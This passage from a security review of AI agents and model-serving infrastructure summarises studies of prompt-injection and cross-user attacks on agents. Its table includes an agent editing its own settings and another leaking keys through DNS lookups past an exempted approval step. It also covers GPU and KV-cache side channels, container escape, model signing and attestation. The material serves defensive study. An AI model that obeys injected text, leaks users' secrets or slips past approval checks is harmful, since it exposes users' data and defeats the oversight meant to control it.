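Seven attacks succeeded against IronClaw and seven against Nanobot, but IronClaw lacked the features that four of the tests required, so only 12 attacks applied to it, compared with 15 for Nanobot. The one-in-three standard suits a security test because real attackers can retry, but the table therefore shows which attacks are possible, not how reliably they work.

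Two attacks succeeded against all four agents. In the first, a user asked for a secret that another user had told the agent, and the agent revealed it. In the second, the attacker told the agent to message a third person, and it did, even though the agents were designed on the assumption that they would only reply to people who write to them. In both attacks, the attacker is a permitted user who makes a request and does not need to hide instructions in a document. The agents have no rules about whose data belongs to whom or whom they may contact, and training a model to ignore injected instructions would not add such rules.

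A live experiment found similar behaviour. According to *aiAuthZ*, Shapira and colleagues had 20 researchers interact for two weeks with agents that had email, chat, files and a command line. The agents sometimes obeyed people who were not their owners and disclosed sensitive data. (People who share a graphics processor can also be exposed to one another through the hardware, which is a separate problem.)

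Sandboxing blocked most of the attacks it was designed to stop. OpenClaw has no sandbox by default, and all five attacks in that group succeeded against it. The other three agents blocked 13 of 15 attempts. None of them let the attacker rewrite the agent's code, read secrets from its environment variables or collect credentials from the user's home folder. The other two attempts succeeded because of small mistakes, and exposed IronClaw's configuration and NemoClaw's system prompt.

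A sandbox protects only what is outside it. NemoClaw puts the whole agent in a container, including every user's conversation and every skill. It failed all five tests of isolation between these.

Most of the tests used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, and a stronger model might have refused. The researchers repeated the attacks on two of the agents with three other models.

| Model | Successful attacks on OpenClaw | Successful attacks on IronClaw |
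|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 16 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 6 |

Pirch and colleagues conclude that the choice of model has a negligible effect on a substantial part of the attacks. That holds for IronClaw, but on OpenClaw, 11 attacks that had worked with Qwen3.5 failed with GPT-5.5, which hardly seems negligible. But to save money, the researchers did not rework the failed OpenClaw attacks for the new models, as a determined attacker would. On IronClaw, a simple prompt injection overcame Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal to reveal another user's secret. GPT-5.5 still retrieved the secret but redacted it in its answer, so only the model's own behavior still protected it.

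Some of OpenClaw's failures were typical of immature software. For instance, its security audit looked for a dangerous programming command but missed it if it was split across two lines. More than 100 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw were publicly listed between its release in November 2025 and April 2026. The researchers reported their findings to all four developers, so later versions may be more secure.

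### Which principles did the attacks break?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines 11 attacks on real products to determine which security principles each one violated. Three of the principles (least privilege, tamper resistance and complete mediation) go back to 1970s work by Anderson and by Saltzer and Schroeder. Another, secure information flow, requires that data move only where the policy allows, even after a program has legitimately read it. The last, "human weak link", requires designers to account for mistakes by users, administrators and developers.

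All 11 attacks violated secure information flow. The table lists the other principles that the paper marks for each.

| Target | What the attack did | Other principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Hid private data in a link (the 2024 attack) | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| ChatGPT memory | Sent later conversations to the attacker | Tamper resistance |
| Devin, a coding agent | Made its file system available on the public internet | Least privilege |
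| Devin, second attack | Sent passwords and keys to the attacker | Least privilege |
| Amp, a coding agent | Edited its own settings to allow the attacker's commands | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek | Ran a script in the user's browser and stole a login token | Complete mediation |
| Command-line tools that use a model | Printed control codes that took over the terminal window | Complete mediation |
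| ChatGPT Operator, a browser agent | Copied personal details from a logged-in site to the attacker's page | Human weak link |
| Cursor, a code editor | Leaked credentials after reading a ticket in a work-tracking system | Least privilege |
| Claude Code | Leaked keys through internet name lookups | Least privilege |
| Agents that operate a computer's screen | Copied a command from a web page and ran it | Least privilege, human weak link |

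Least privilege comes second with six attacks, followed by complete mediation with three, and tamper resistance and human weak link with two each. The smaller totals are approximate because the paper's text and table differ slightly. For example, the text also attributes the ChatGPT memory attack to excessive privilege, and it says the Cursor attack broke four principles, while the table marks two.

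The unanimous result for information flow supports the argument that access control alone is not enough, since many of these agents were allowed to read the data they leaked. But the result is unanimous partly because the paper uses the category broadly. It covers both secrets sent to an attacker and untrusted instructions received from one, so almost any successful prompt injection would count.

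Rehberger found ten of the 11 attacks, and his site, Embrace The Red, is among the paper's listed affiliations. The paper calls the attacks representative, but one researcher's discoveries are likely to reflect the products and techniques that interest him.

The cases also give reasons to doubt that user approval is a dependable safeguard. Claude Code required approval for many commands that could send data out, but its developers had exempted a common network test, which the attack used. The Cursor attack worked only if a developer had turned off confirmations, which people do so an agent can work uninterrupted. In the WhatsApp case, the user saw a confirmation box but had little chance of spotting the problem.

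### How often do these attacks happen?

Collections of cases can't show what attacks across applications have done in practice, because researchers publish attacks that work and are new, and they test the products they can get hold of. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of published attacks on agents, warns that its counts show how often an attack appears in the literature, not how often it occurs. Several of its entries may also come from the same source, and it includes attacks that have only been described in theory.

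Far fewer actual incidents are on public record. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting, finds an extensive academic literature but relatively few documented cases in operation. Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that in August 2026 OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, again ranked prompt injection as the top threat to applications built on language models, although known incidents were limited.

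The best measurements come from the public web. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026). They checked the matches by hand and confirmed about 12,000 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight pages per million. These pages belonged to only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the archive.

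Two further sources brought the total to 15,387 injections, of which 13 were meant to steal data. The largest group was meant to make AI systems produce rubbish, such as strings of random numbers. Thousands more were defensive. They told AI crawlers not to reuse personal information or copyrighted text, or were designed to expose automated visitors. Website owners had placed most of the injections on their own sites.

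The team also tested whether such text works by asking 13 models to summarise a page, over 5,200 trials. The highest rate at which models followed the injected instruction was 8%, for smaller models given the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

Google reached a similar conclusion in April 2026 after scanning several editions of the same archive. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses in AI answers, and a few crude attempts at theft or destruction. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no counts, so it is hard to tell how large the increase was in absolute terms.

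Both studies probably miss the most dangerous attacks. They look for familiar phrases, which a careful attacker would avoid, and neither covers private channels. EchoLeak arrived by email, and the WhatsApp attacks came through a tool description and a chat message, none of which would appear in a web archive. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools to target agents with indirect prompt injection.

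Surveys of companies give a far higher figure. *aiAuthZ* cites a 2026 survey in which 88% of organisations reported a confirmed or suspected security incident involving an AI agent in the previous year. Because that figure includes suspected incidents and can include accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong file, it is weak evidence of how often attackers stole data across application boundaries.

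The rate of such thefts is unknown. Few cases are public, but that is only weak evidence that thefts are rare. Companies have little reason to publicise a theft, and many may not notice one, because the agent's log can look much the same as it does after a legitimate request.

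## Do workloads that share a GPU or a model server stay separate?

In the attacks described so far, the attacker had to get a message, a web page or a tool to the victim's agent. An attacker who shares a GPU or a model server with the victim may be able to skip that step. Data can leak through the GPU or the server's cache of earlier work, even if the two use separate accounts and exchange nothing.

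### Who manages the memory on a GPU

A server GPU usually has its own memory, separate from the main memory that the processor's page tables divide up. To run a model there, a program asks the driver to reserve GPU memory, copies the weights and the prompt across, and launches a long series of short routines called kernels, which are unrelated to the operating system's kernel. Each program runs in a context, which Gu, Levine and colleagues compare to a process in *Behind Bars*. On NVIDIA's chips, contexts take turns by default, and a scheduler inside the GPU allots the time.

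The GPU also has its own page tables. When a GPU routine needs a page that is still in main memory, the GPU's memory unit records the fault in a buffer and interrupts the CPU, and the driver then has the page copied to the GPU's memory (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026, *PAGE404*). So the operating system decides which programs may use the GPU, but after that their separation depends on the driver and the GPU's firmware and hardware, which all belong to the trusted computing base.

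A GPU can also read and write main memory directly. A unit called the IOMMU limits this access to the regions that the driver has set aside for the device. *GPUBreach* (2026) shows that an attacker can gain full control of the machine even when this limit holds. The attack flips bits in GPU memory, a technique that can also corrupt a model's weights, to take over the GPU's page tables. The IOMMU still confines the attack to the driver's own buffers in main memory, but the driver uses data from those buffers in dozens of places without checking it. The attack gains control of the machine by altering one queue of messages in those buffers.

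Some GPU memory lies outside the page tables. Each compute unit on the chip has a fast scratch area called local memory, typically 16 to 64 kilobytes, where routines keep data they are about to reuse.

### LeftoverLocals

In January 2024, Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* reported that GPUs from several makers did not clear local memory between one program's routine and the next. An attacker with no special privileges could use fewer than ten lines of code to launch a routine that copied whatever the previous one had left there.

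The researchers tested 11 devices from seven vendors and found the leak on GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. Google later found it on some Imagination GPUs. NVIDIA and Arm said their devices were not affected, and the researchers did not find the leak on the Intel devices they tested. Earlier researchers had found similar leaks on NVIDIA GPUs, which may be why NVIDIA had already dealt with the problem.

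On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, 84 compute units with 64 kilobytes each leaked about 5.5 megabytes at a time. The demonstration used a model with seven billion weights in roughly 33 layers, and one reading per layer came to about 181 megabytes per query. The attack had two steps:

1. The attacker collected fragments of the weights, enough to recognise which public model the victim was running, and downloaded a copy.
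2. The attacker then watched for the model's last layer. Its weights were too large to steal, but the attacker now had them. Its input was only about 4 kilobytes and fitted entirely in local memory. Multiplying the two gave the next word of the victim's answer.

Trail of Bits describes its copy of the answer as highly accurate, with some repeated, missing or wrong words, but gives no percentage for how much it recovered. However, the researchers had replaced a routine in the victim's software, llama.cpp, with a more conventional version to keep the demonstration simple. The attacker's program also had to run on the same machine at the same time. That was possible between users and between containers on a Linux server, but on phones only when the two apps ran side by side or the user switched quickly between them. The researchers thought most large cloud services were probably safe because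 they rarely share GPUs in this way, but could not confirm it.

Apple fixed the flaw in its A17 and M3 chips, but a MacBook Air with the older M2 still leaked in a retest that month. Qualcomm patched the firmware of some devices, and Imagination released a corrected development kit. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a new operating mode that stops processes from running in parallel and clears registers between them. In July 2024, Ubuntu's *CVE-2023-4969* (2024) still listed the firmware package in its supported releases as vulnerable, with the fix deferred.

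Clearing the memory is simple in principle, but it has to happen before another routine runs. One open-source driver for AMD's GPUs already wiped local memory after each routine, but it used a second routine to do so, and an attacker's routine could get into the queue between the two.

### Hardware partitions

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides one large GPU into up to seven instances. Each has its own compute units, memory channels and share of the main cache, so a program in one instance should not be able to read or slow down another's work.

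Gu and colleagues found an exception on an H100. When a program launches a routine, the GPU issues a memory barrier, a command that keeps memory operations in order, which also affects the other instances. An attacker in another instance can detect these launches by timing a particular kind of read, which slows down when they happen. This is a side channel, a leak through an effect of the computation, such as its duration, rather than through the data itself. The pattern of launches revealed which language model the victim was running and roughly how many tokens went in and came out.

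Nazaraliyev and colleagues found two more channels on NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a processor and a GPU in one module. The hardware counts how often the GPU uses each region of main memory so that it can move frequently used pages closer, and all instances share these counters. The instances also share the driver, which responds more slowly when another instance is keeping it busy. From these delays the researchers estimated the number of tokens in a request with an average error of 4.6 tokens, though they used only 20 prompts, one small model and one request at a time. They also told language models apart with more than 90% accuracy. A classifier trained on one cloud provider's machine was right 72% of the time on another's.

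NVIDIA told the researchers that it did not consider the leak a security issue because it was coarse. That seems fair for most customers, since a prompt's length reveals far less than its text. But NVIDIA advertises the separation between instances as complete, so customers who rely on that description are getting less separation than they were promised.

### What response times reveal about other people's prompts

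A model server can leak text it processes. For each token of a prompt, the model computes two sets of numbers, keys and values, which it needs for every later token. With a long prompt, this computation accounts for much of the wait before the first word of the answer. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts that begin identically have the same keys and values up to the first difference. Servers therefore store them in a key-value (KV) cache and reuse them.

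*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains how a server finds a match. It cuts the prompt into blocks and labels each one with a hash *H*, a short fingerprint of the data:

*h*₀ = *H*(block 0), *h*ⱼ = *H*(*h*ⱼ₋₁, block *j*)

Each label depends on all the text so far but contains nothing that identifies the user. The operating system cannot separate the users' entries because the server is a single process that holds them all in its memory.

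Suppose a clinic's software sends prompts that begin with a diagnosis, followed by several pages of standard instructions that an attacker knows. The attacker sends the same pages with different diagnoses in front. On a model with eight billion weights, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, measured about 150 milliseconds to the first token for a cached prompt and about 417 for one delayed to look uncached. With times like those, the attacker might see this:

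| Diagnosis guessed | Time to first token | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 421 ms | Nobody has sent this recently |
| Diabetes | 413 ms | Nobody has sent this recently |
| Epilepsy | 150 ms | Somebody has |

If the attacker guesses the wrong diagnosis, the first label changes and therefore so does every later one, so the server has to recompute all the pages. The attacker doesn't learn who sent the prompt. They also can't usefully repeat a guess for a while, because their own prompt is now in the cache.

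Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial services in September and October 2024. They sent prompts from one account and timed the responses to similar prompts from another. Eight services cached prompts, and seven of those shared a cache among all customers for at least one model. One of the seven, OpenAI, shared a cache for a model that turns text into numerical representations for search, but not for the chat model they tested. At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them. According to Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026), in *CacheSolidarity*, OpenAI now separates caches by organisation and Anthropic by workspace. The popular open-source server vLLM does not separate users by default, but operators can do so by adding a secret value, or salt, to the cache labels.

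Yan and Zhang ran three published attacks against an unprotected server. The figures show how often each attack found its target within 10,000 guesses.

| What the attacker tried to recover | 1.8 billion weights | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token of a private detail, from 467 candidates | 6.2% | 33.4% | 92.4% |
| A name and a condition, from 250,000 pairs | 0.0% | 34.2% | 59.4% |
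| Next token, from the order in which the server answers a batch of guesses | 67.6% | 81.8% | 68.8% |

The first two attacks rely on the time saved by a cache hit, which is greater on larger models. The third relies on the server handling the longest match first, so it also works well on a small model.

The server handled one request at a time in these tests, which helps the attacker. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured the signal on a vLLM server with real users. The probability that a cached prompt would come back faster than an uncached one was 0.650 under ordinary traffic, but fell to 0.531, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, when other requests overlapped with the probes about 61% of the time. Success rates from a quiet laboratory server therefore probably overstate the danger on a busy one, although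 an attacker can wait for a quiet hour. Two small trials with SGLang, another server program, were inconclusive.

Separate caches at the model provider also don't protect customers of a relay service that forwards many people's requests without telling the provider whose they are. *KeyPooling* (2026) reports recovering prompts through a live commercial relay. To prevent this, the relay would have to pass on each customer's identity for caching, including when it retries or reroutes a request.

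An attacker who could read the cache itself, for example through a flaw like LeftoverLocals, could reconstruct users' input from the stored keys and values instead of guessing it. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes work by Luo and colleagues, who did this and proposed scrambling the keys and values as a defence. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) then defeated that defence on eleven models. Its attack recovered every token of the prompts, and a further step approximately restored their order.

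### The cost of separate caches

Giving each user a separate cache reduced the success of all three attacks to 1% or less in Yan and Zhang's tests, but it also slowed the server. On the 14-billion-weight model, the typical wait for the first token rose by 44% to 46%. On the 8-billion-weight model, the server reached its limit at about 14 requests per second, while a server with a shared cache handled about 1.6 times as many. The slowdown depends on how much text different users have in common. It is large for a service that puts the same long instructions before every prompt and small for one whose customers each work on their own documents.

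Several groups have tried to keep most of the cache sharing. *CachePrune* (2026) shares only the parts of a prompt that it classifies as not private. Pennas and colleagues let a second user reuse a cached passage but stop other users from reusing the owner's text beyond that passage, which gave up to 30% lower latency than separate caches. An attacker whose first guess is right still succeeds, and Pennas and colleagues estimate that this would expose about 3% of prompts. Yan and Zhang keep the cache shared and delay the answer once someone has tried several continuations of the same sensitive passage. This reduced the attacks' success rate to 0.4% or less and barely affected ordinary users. Like *CachePrune*, this method depends on identifying which passages are sensitive, whereas separate caches work whatever the prompts contain.

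### A container that opened the host

Cloud services often run each customer's model in a container, a package of software that has its own view of the file system but uses the host's kernel. A container can't access the GPU by default. On NVIDIA hardware, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives it access. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity.

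When a container starts, the toolkit runs a small program on the host with full privileges to set up the GPU. That program inherited its environment variables, which are settings that affect how programs run, from the container's image. The Linux variable `LD_PRELOAD` makes a program load an extra library of code before it does anything else. An attacker could set it to a library inside the image, and the toolkit's program, another confused deputy, would load and run that library on the host with full privileges. The attack took a three-line build file and gave the attacker control of the host, including any other customers' models and data there.

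Wiz reported the flaw in May 2025, and NVIDIA published its bulletin in July, with a fix in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit. Wiz had disclosed a similar container escape in the same toolkit the year before. After two such flaws, it is hard to dispute Wiz's advice that containers should not be the only barrier between customers, although the company sells cloud security and so has an interest in alarming its readers.

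### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it stops | What can still leak | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing GPU memory between programs | Reading leftover data | Timing, cached prompts | A little time per routine; in AMD's mode, no parallel processes |
| Hardware partitions | Direct access to a neighbour's memory, most interference | Model identity and token counts | Fixed shares of the chip |
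| Per-user caches | Timing attacks on another user's prompts | Anything through the hardware or the host | Slower first token, fewer requests per server |
| One virtual machine per tenant, each with its own GPU | Container escapes, leftovers from other tenants | Some activity, if the GPUs share a link | A whole GPU and a copy of the model for each tenant |

Clearing memory adds little enough overhead that every GPU should do it. The choice among the other defenses depends on what the tenants share. People who use the same copy of a model need separate caches, or one of the newer schemes, because partitions and virtual machines don't separate users within a server process. Customers who bring their own code need a virtual machine, since a partition doesn't protect against a container escape.

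Partitions and virtual machines also take up memory. An 80-gigabyte GPU split into seven equal parts has at most about 11 gigabytes per part, too little for a 16-gigabyte model with eight billion weights. Providers can save money by letting several virtual machines share one GPU, but this brings back some of the leakage. Jin, Guo and Zhang carried out side-channel attacks between virtual machines through the GPU's address-translation cache. Separate GPUs may still share a link, and *NVBleed* (2025) demonstrated leaks over such links, including on an eight-GPU Google cloud machine. A tenant who wants to rule out these leaks has to rent all the GPUs on the link.

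## How can a system check that the model it runs is the one that was released?

Suppose a hospital wants to run an open model with 70 billion weights on its own server. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 140 gigabytes. Its developer has split it into 30 files, called shards, and uploaded them to a model hub, a website that stores and distributes models. The download also includes a configuration file that describes the network's layers, a tokenizer that converts text into tokens, and a template that puts a conversation into the format the model learned in training. Someone who broke into the hub, the developer's account or the hospital's server could replace any of these files.

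### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 32-byte value. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, although the two inputs differ by a single bit. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as a given one, so if the hospital has the right hash for each file, it can check its copies.

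An attacker who can replace a shard on the hub could also replace a list of hashes stored beside it, so the developer signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard signature format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). An OMS signature file contains a manifest, which lists every file with its hash, and one signature over the whole manifest. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, each entry also gives the file's path, so an attacker cannot swap two genuine shards undetected.

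If someone changes one byte in shard 17, the hospital's check might look like this (the hashes are invented):

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash the hospital computes | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shard 16 | 7be1…04 | 7be1…04 | Yes |
| Shard 17 | c93a…5f | 10d8…b2 | No |
| Tokenizer | 42f6…91 | 42f6…91 | Yes |
| Configuration | e07c…3d | e07c…3d | Yes |

Some publishers sign only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) shows that this lets an attacker change the templates and other files that affect the model's behaviour. Signing the whole release and checking it before use prevents that attack, but the paper finds that developers rarely do so on open hubs.

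Signing also requires someone to look after the private key. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids long-lived keys, and Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends it as the default for models.

1. The developer, or the program that runs the training, proves its identity through OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that links this identity to a new key and lasts only long enough to sign one model.
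3. The developer's software hashes the files and signs the manifest.
4. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a public record that accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to alter old ones unnoticed.
5. The hospital checks the signature and the signer's identity, then computes the hashes again and compares them with the manifest.

The hospital has to know whose identity to expect, because attackers can get valid certificates in their own names. A rogue employee could still wrongly sign as the developer, but this would leave a public entry in the log. The developer can find the entry afterwards, but only if someone is watching the log. Google also notes that the guarantee assumes a trustworthy training system. If an attacker changed the model before the developer signed it, the signature covers the changed model.

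### Some model files can run code

Many older models come as pickle files, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding those objects. One of those instructions can call almost any function that Python can import, so a malicious file can start a command shell before anyone prompts the model. The shell has all the rights of the process that loaded the file.

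Safetensors, a newer format, contains no instructions for the loader to run. A safetensors file begins with a header that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest is numbers that the loader only has to copy into memory. The loader gets the model's structure from somewhere else, usually a trusted library. If the structure comes as Python code from the same download, loading the model again risks running malicious code.

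Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, compared the formats that popular machine-learning frameworks use. Some of their results were:

| Format and setting | What the file contains | Can loading it run code from the file's author? |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, unrestricted pickle | Python objects, possibly the whole model | Yes, by design |
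| PyTorch, weights only | Weights and simple data types | The loader rejects everything else |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Weights and a graph of operations | Yes, by design |
| ONNX | Weights and a graph limited to predefined operations | Unlikely |
| Keras, safe mode | Weights and a description of the model in JSON | The setting should prevent it, but had flaws |

The Keras case shows that a data format is only as safe as the program that reads it. Keras looked up names in a plain-text JSON file and imported the matching Python functions. The researchers listed `subprocess.run`, a function that starts other programs, as a layer of the model, and Keras ran it while loading the file. They found six previously unknown flaws in Keras and Skops, another library advertised as loading models safely, and each flaw let an attacker run code. Google's security team eventually told them that it would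 no longer treat Keras's safe mode as a security boundary, although the Keras developers fixed the flaws.

Hugging Face, the largest open hub, scans uploaded files for dangerous content. By April 2025, according to figures cited by Digregorio and colleagues, one of its scanning partners had checked 4.47 million model versions and flagged 352,000 issues in 51,700 models. Those figures include files that were only suspicious, so they overstate the number of attacks. A separate three-month study found 91 malicious models on the site. The scanners also missed files that exploited new flaws Digregorio and colleagues had found.

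The hospital can use the signature on a pickle file to identify whose code will run when the file loads. This is useful if the hospital trusts that developer, but a signed file can still be unsafe to load. The hospital should check the signature before loading the file, because a malicious pickle runs its code as it loads and could interfere with a later check.

### Checks by the operating system

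If the hospital checks the files when it downloads them on Monday and an intruder changes a shard on Tuesday, the server will use the changed shard the next time it starts the model. Hashing every file before each start would take 70 seconds at two gigabytes per second, and a file could still change in the short gap between the check and the load. The operating system can close that gap because every read from the disk goes through the kernel.

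This works only if the kernel itself is genuine. With secure boot, the computer's firmware checks the signature on the boot loader, the small program that starts the operating system. The boot loader then checks the kernel. Secure boot stops at the kernel, so it does not cover model files.

Linux can extend the checks to files with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). When a program opens a file that the administrator's policy covers, IMA hashes the file. It can compare the result with a signed reference value and refuse access if they differ. It can also just record the hash in a log and add it to a register in the computer's security chip, the TPM. Software cannot write to that register directly. It can only ask the chip to combine the old value with a new hash *h*:

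*R*(new) = *H*( *R*(old) followed by *h* )

The final value depends on every hash and their order, so an intruder cannot remove a log entry undetected without restarting the machine. Typical IMA policies cover programs and kernel modules but not data such as weights, so the hospital would have to add a rule for them. IMA would then normally read a whole shard before letting the program use any of it.

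Two other Linux features, dm-verity and fs-verity, check data in small pieces as a program reads it. dm-verity protects a whole read-only volume, and fs-verity protects single files. Both use a hash tree. If the hospital puts the model on a dm-verity volume, the system divides the 140 gigabytes into blocks of 4,096 bytes and hashes each one, which gives about 34 million hashes. Each hash is 32 bytes, so 128 of them fit in a block. The system packs the hashes into blocks, hashes those blocks, and repeats this until only one block is left.

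| Level | Number of blocks |
|---|---|
| Model data | 34,179,688 |
| 1 | 267,029 |
| 2 | 2,087 |
| 3 | 17 |
| 4 | 1 |

The hash of that last block is the root hash. The kernel has to trust only these 32 bytes. The tree takes up 1.1 gigabytes, less than 1% of the model's size.

If the intruder changes one byte, the read fails when the inference program reads the block that contains it, because the kernel computes a hash that doesn't match the one in level 1. The intruder could also replace the hash in level 1, but then the level 1 block that holds it would no longer match its hash in level 2, and so on up to the root. To check a block of data, the kernel computes at most five hashes, one for the data and one for each level, and it can skip any part of the tree it has recently checked. With fs-verity, each of the 30 shards would have its own three-level tree and its own root hash.

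The root hash has to be stored where the intruder cannot change it, such as in signed startup settings. Because it differs from the hashes in the developer's manifest, the hospital would check the manifest once, build the volume from the verified files, and sign the new root hash itself. The kernel would then detect any change on the disk, but not changes to the copy of the weights in memory.

### How much of this do people use?

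Signing is routine on a few hubs. NVIDIA uses OMS to sign every model it hosts in its NGC Catalog. OpenSSF has integrated OMS into Google's Kaggle hub and worked with Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically when developers upload them. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured signing on Hugging Face and on older software registries, but there seems to be no comparable count for 2026. Data on how many users check signatures is even harder to find. OpenSSF recommends checking signatures at upload, at deployment and whenever a developer builds a new model from an existing one.

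A signed release may not cover the file that people run. A hospital whose GPUs lack the memory for a 140-gigabyte model might choose a quantised copy, which stores the weights at lower precision and takes up roughly 40 gigabytes at about four bits per weight. Somebody other than the developer usually makes these copies, and the developer's signature no longer applies because every weight file has changed. The person who made the copy could sign it, but that would show only who made it, not whether they converted the original faithfully. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Building Trust in AI Supply Chains* describes three levels of maturity for model signing, the second of which includes linking a model's signature to those on the models it came from.

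The hospital could repeat the conversion and compare hashes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined whether this is possible for the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories of GGUF files, a popular format for quantised models. Two had no model file, and none of the other 198 recorded everything a third party would need. The original weights and calibration data were available for up to 148 of them, but none recorded the compiler settings and processor type of the conversion software.

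These details matter because processors round differently. Some multiply two numbers and add a third in one step, rounding once, while others round after each operation. The small difference can change the scale that the software chooses for a block of weights, and so the bytes it writes. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories and could reproduce only one from the published description. After they set the right rounding option and copied the precision of each group of weights from the finished file, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on an ordinary x86 processor. The rounding option had a negligible effect on quality in the one model they tested. So the zero out of 198 reflects poor records more than a technical barrier, and publishers could fix much of the problem by recording a few more settings.

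### When the model runs on someone else's machine

Suppose the hospital rents a server instead. The cloud company now controls the kernel, the disk and the root hash, and a message from the server that all checks have passed proves nothing, since a dishonest server could send it too. Attestation replaces that message with a report signed by the hardware. Prem, a company that sells private AI computing, describes the start of the process in its documentation, and the whole exchange usually goes like this:

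1. The client sends the server a random number.
2. The processor writes a report with that number, its security settings and a measurement, which is a hash of the software it has loaded. It signs the report with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
3. The client checks the signature. It also checks the random number, which shows that the report is not an old one, and compares the measurement with the value it expects.
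4. If everything matches, the client encrypts its data with a key that the report identifies, so that only the attested software can decrypt it.

This normally happens inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts to protect it from the cloud company. The measurement covers the virtual machine's firmware and, in many setups, its kernel and startup settings. It doesn't automatically cover the weights, which the server loads later. A provider can include them by putting their dm-verity root hash in the measured startup settings. If someone then changes the weights but keeps the root hash, reads of the changed data fail. If they also change the root hash, the client receives a different measurement.

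The GPU needs its own report, which, according to Prem, proves that the chip is a genuine NVIDIA GPU running in confidential mode. This report doesn't identify the model the GPU is running, so the client needs the processor's report too. The extra protection can have a fairly small effect on speed. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a proposal for attesting every step from training data to deployment, cites tests in which Intel's protections slowed Llama 2 models by less than 10%.

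The best-known system of this kind is Private Cloud Compute, which handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a server can run only code that Apple has signed, and the models have the same integrity protection as the code. Apple publishes the measurements of each release in a transparency log and lets researchers inspect the software. The user's device encrypts its request only to servers whose measurements match an entry in the log.

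| | PCC on Apple's own chips | A confidential virtual machine with an NVIDIA GPU |
|---|---|---|
| What is measured | All code on the server | The virtual machine's startup software, and the GPU's firmware and mode |
| Who vouches for the hardware | Apple | Intel or AMD for the processor, NVIDIA for the GPU |
| What the client compares | The server's measurements with Apple's public log | Both reports with values from the service or its own calculations |

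In June 2026 Apple began extending PCC to Google's data centres for tasks such as tool use by a model. The servers combine confidential virtual machines on Intel processors with NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) reports that Apple and Google wrote open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders can inspect it. Apple wrote in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the full set of protections would be phased in over a summer preview period.

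For the first release of its Private AI Compute service, Google relied on an outside auditor's examination of the design and said it would add further attestation later. An audit can cover things that a hash cannot, such as how staff handle keys. But it describes the system at the time of the audit, whereas a PCC client checks the server before sending any data.

### How attestation can fail

A matching measurement shows that a server runs the published software, but not that the software is free of flaws. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw in `darwin-init`, the program that sets up a PCC server as it starts. The program unpacked archives without checking the file names inside them, so a crafted archive could write files anywhere on the server's data volume with full privileges.

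Two safeguards might have stopped this. However, the function meant to validate the configuration was empty in the published source code, and the SHA-256 hash for each archive was optional, so an attacker who supplied the configuration could leave it out. In Apple's virtual copy of a PCC server, Sentry's researcher used the flaw to send the server's operational data to his own machine, and he received a $150,000 award for the discovery. Because the flaw was part of Apple's published release, a user's phone could not have detected it through a comparison with the log. But the researcher found it because Apple had published the code and the tools for testing it.

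Physical attacks target the key that signs attestation reports. In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks on the memory protections of Intel and AMD processors. Each requires physical access to the server and cheap hardware placed between the processor and its memory. Two of them, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. Battering RAM used a device that cost about $50, and WireTap recovered an attestation key from Intel's SGX system.

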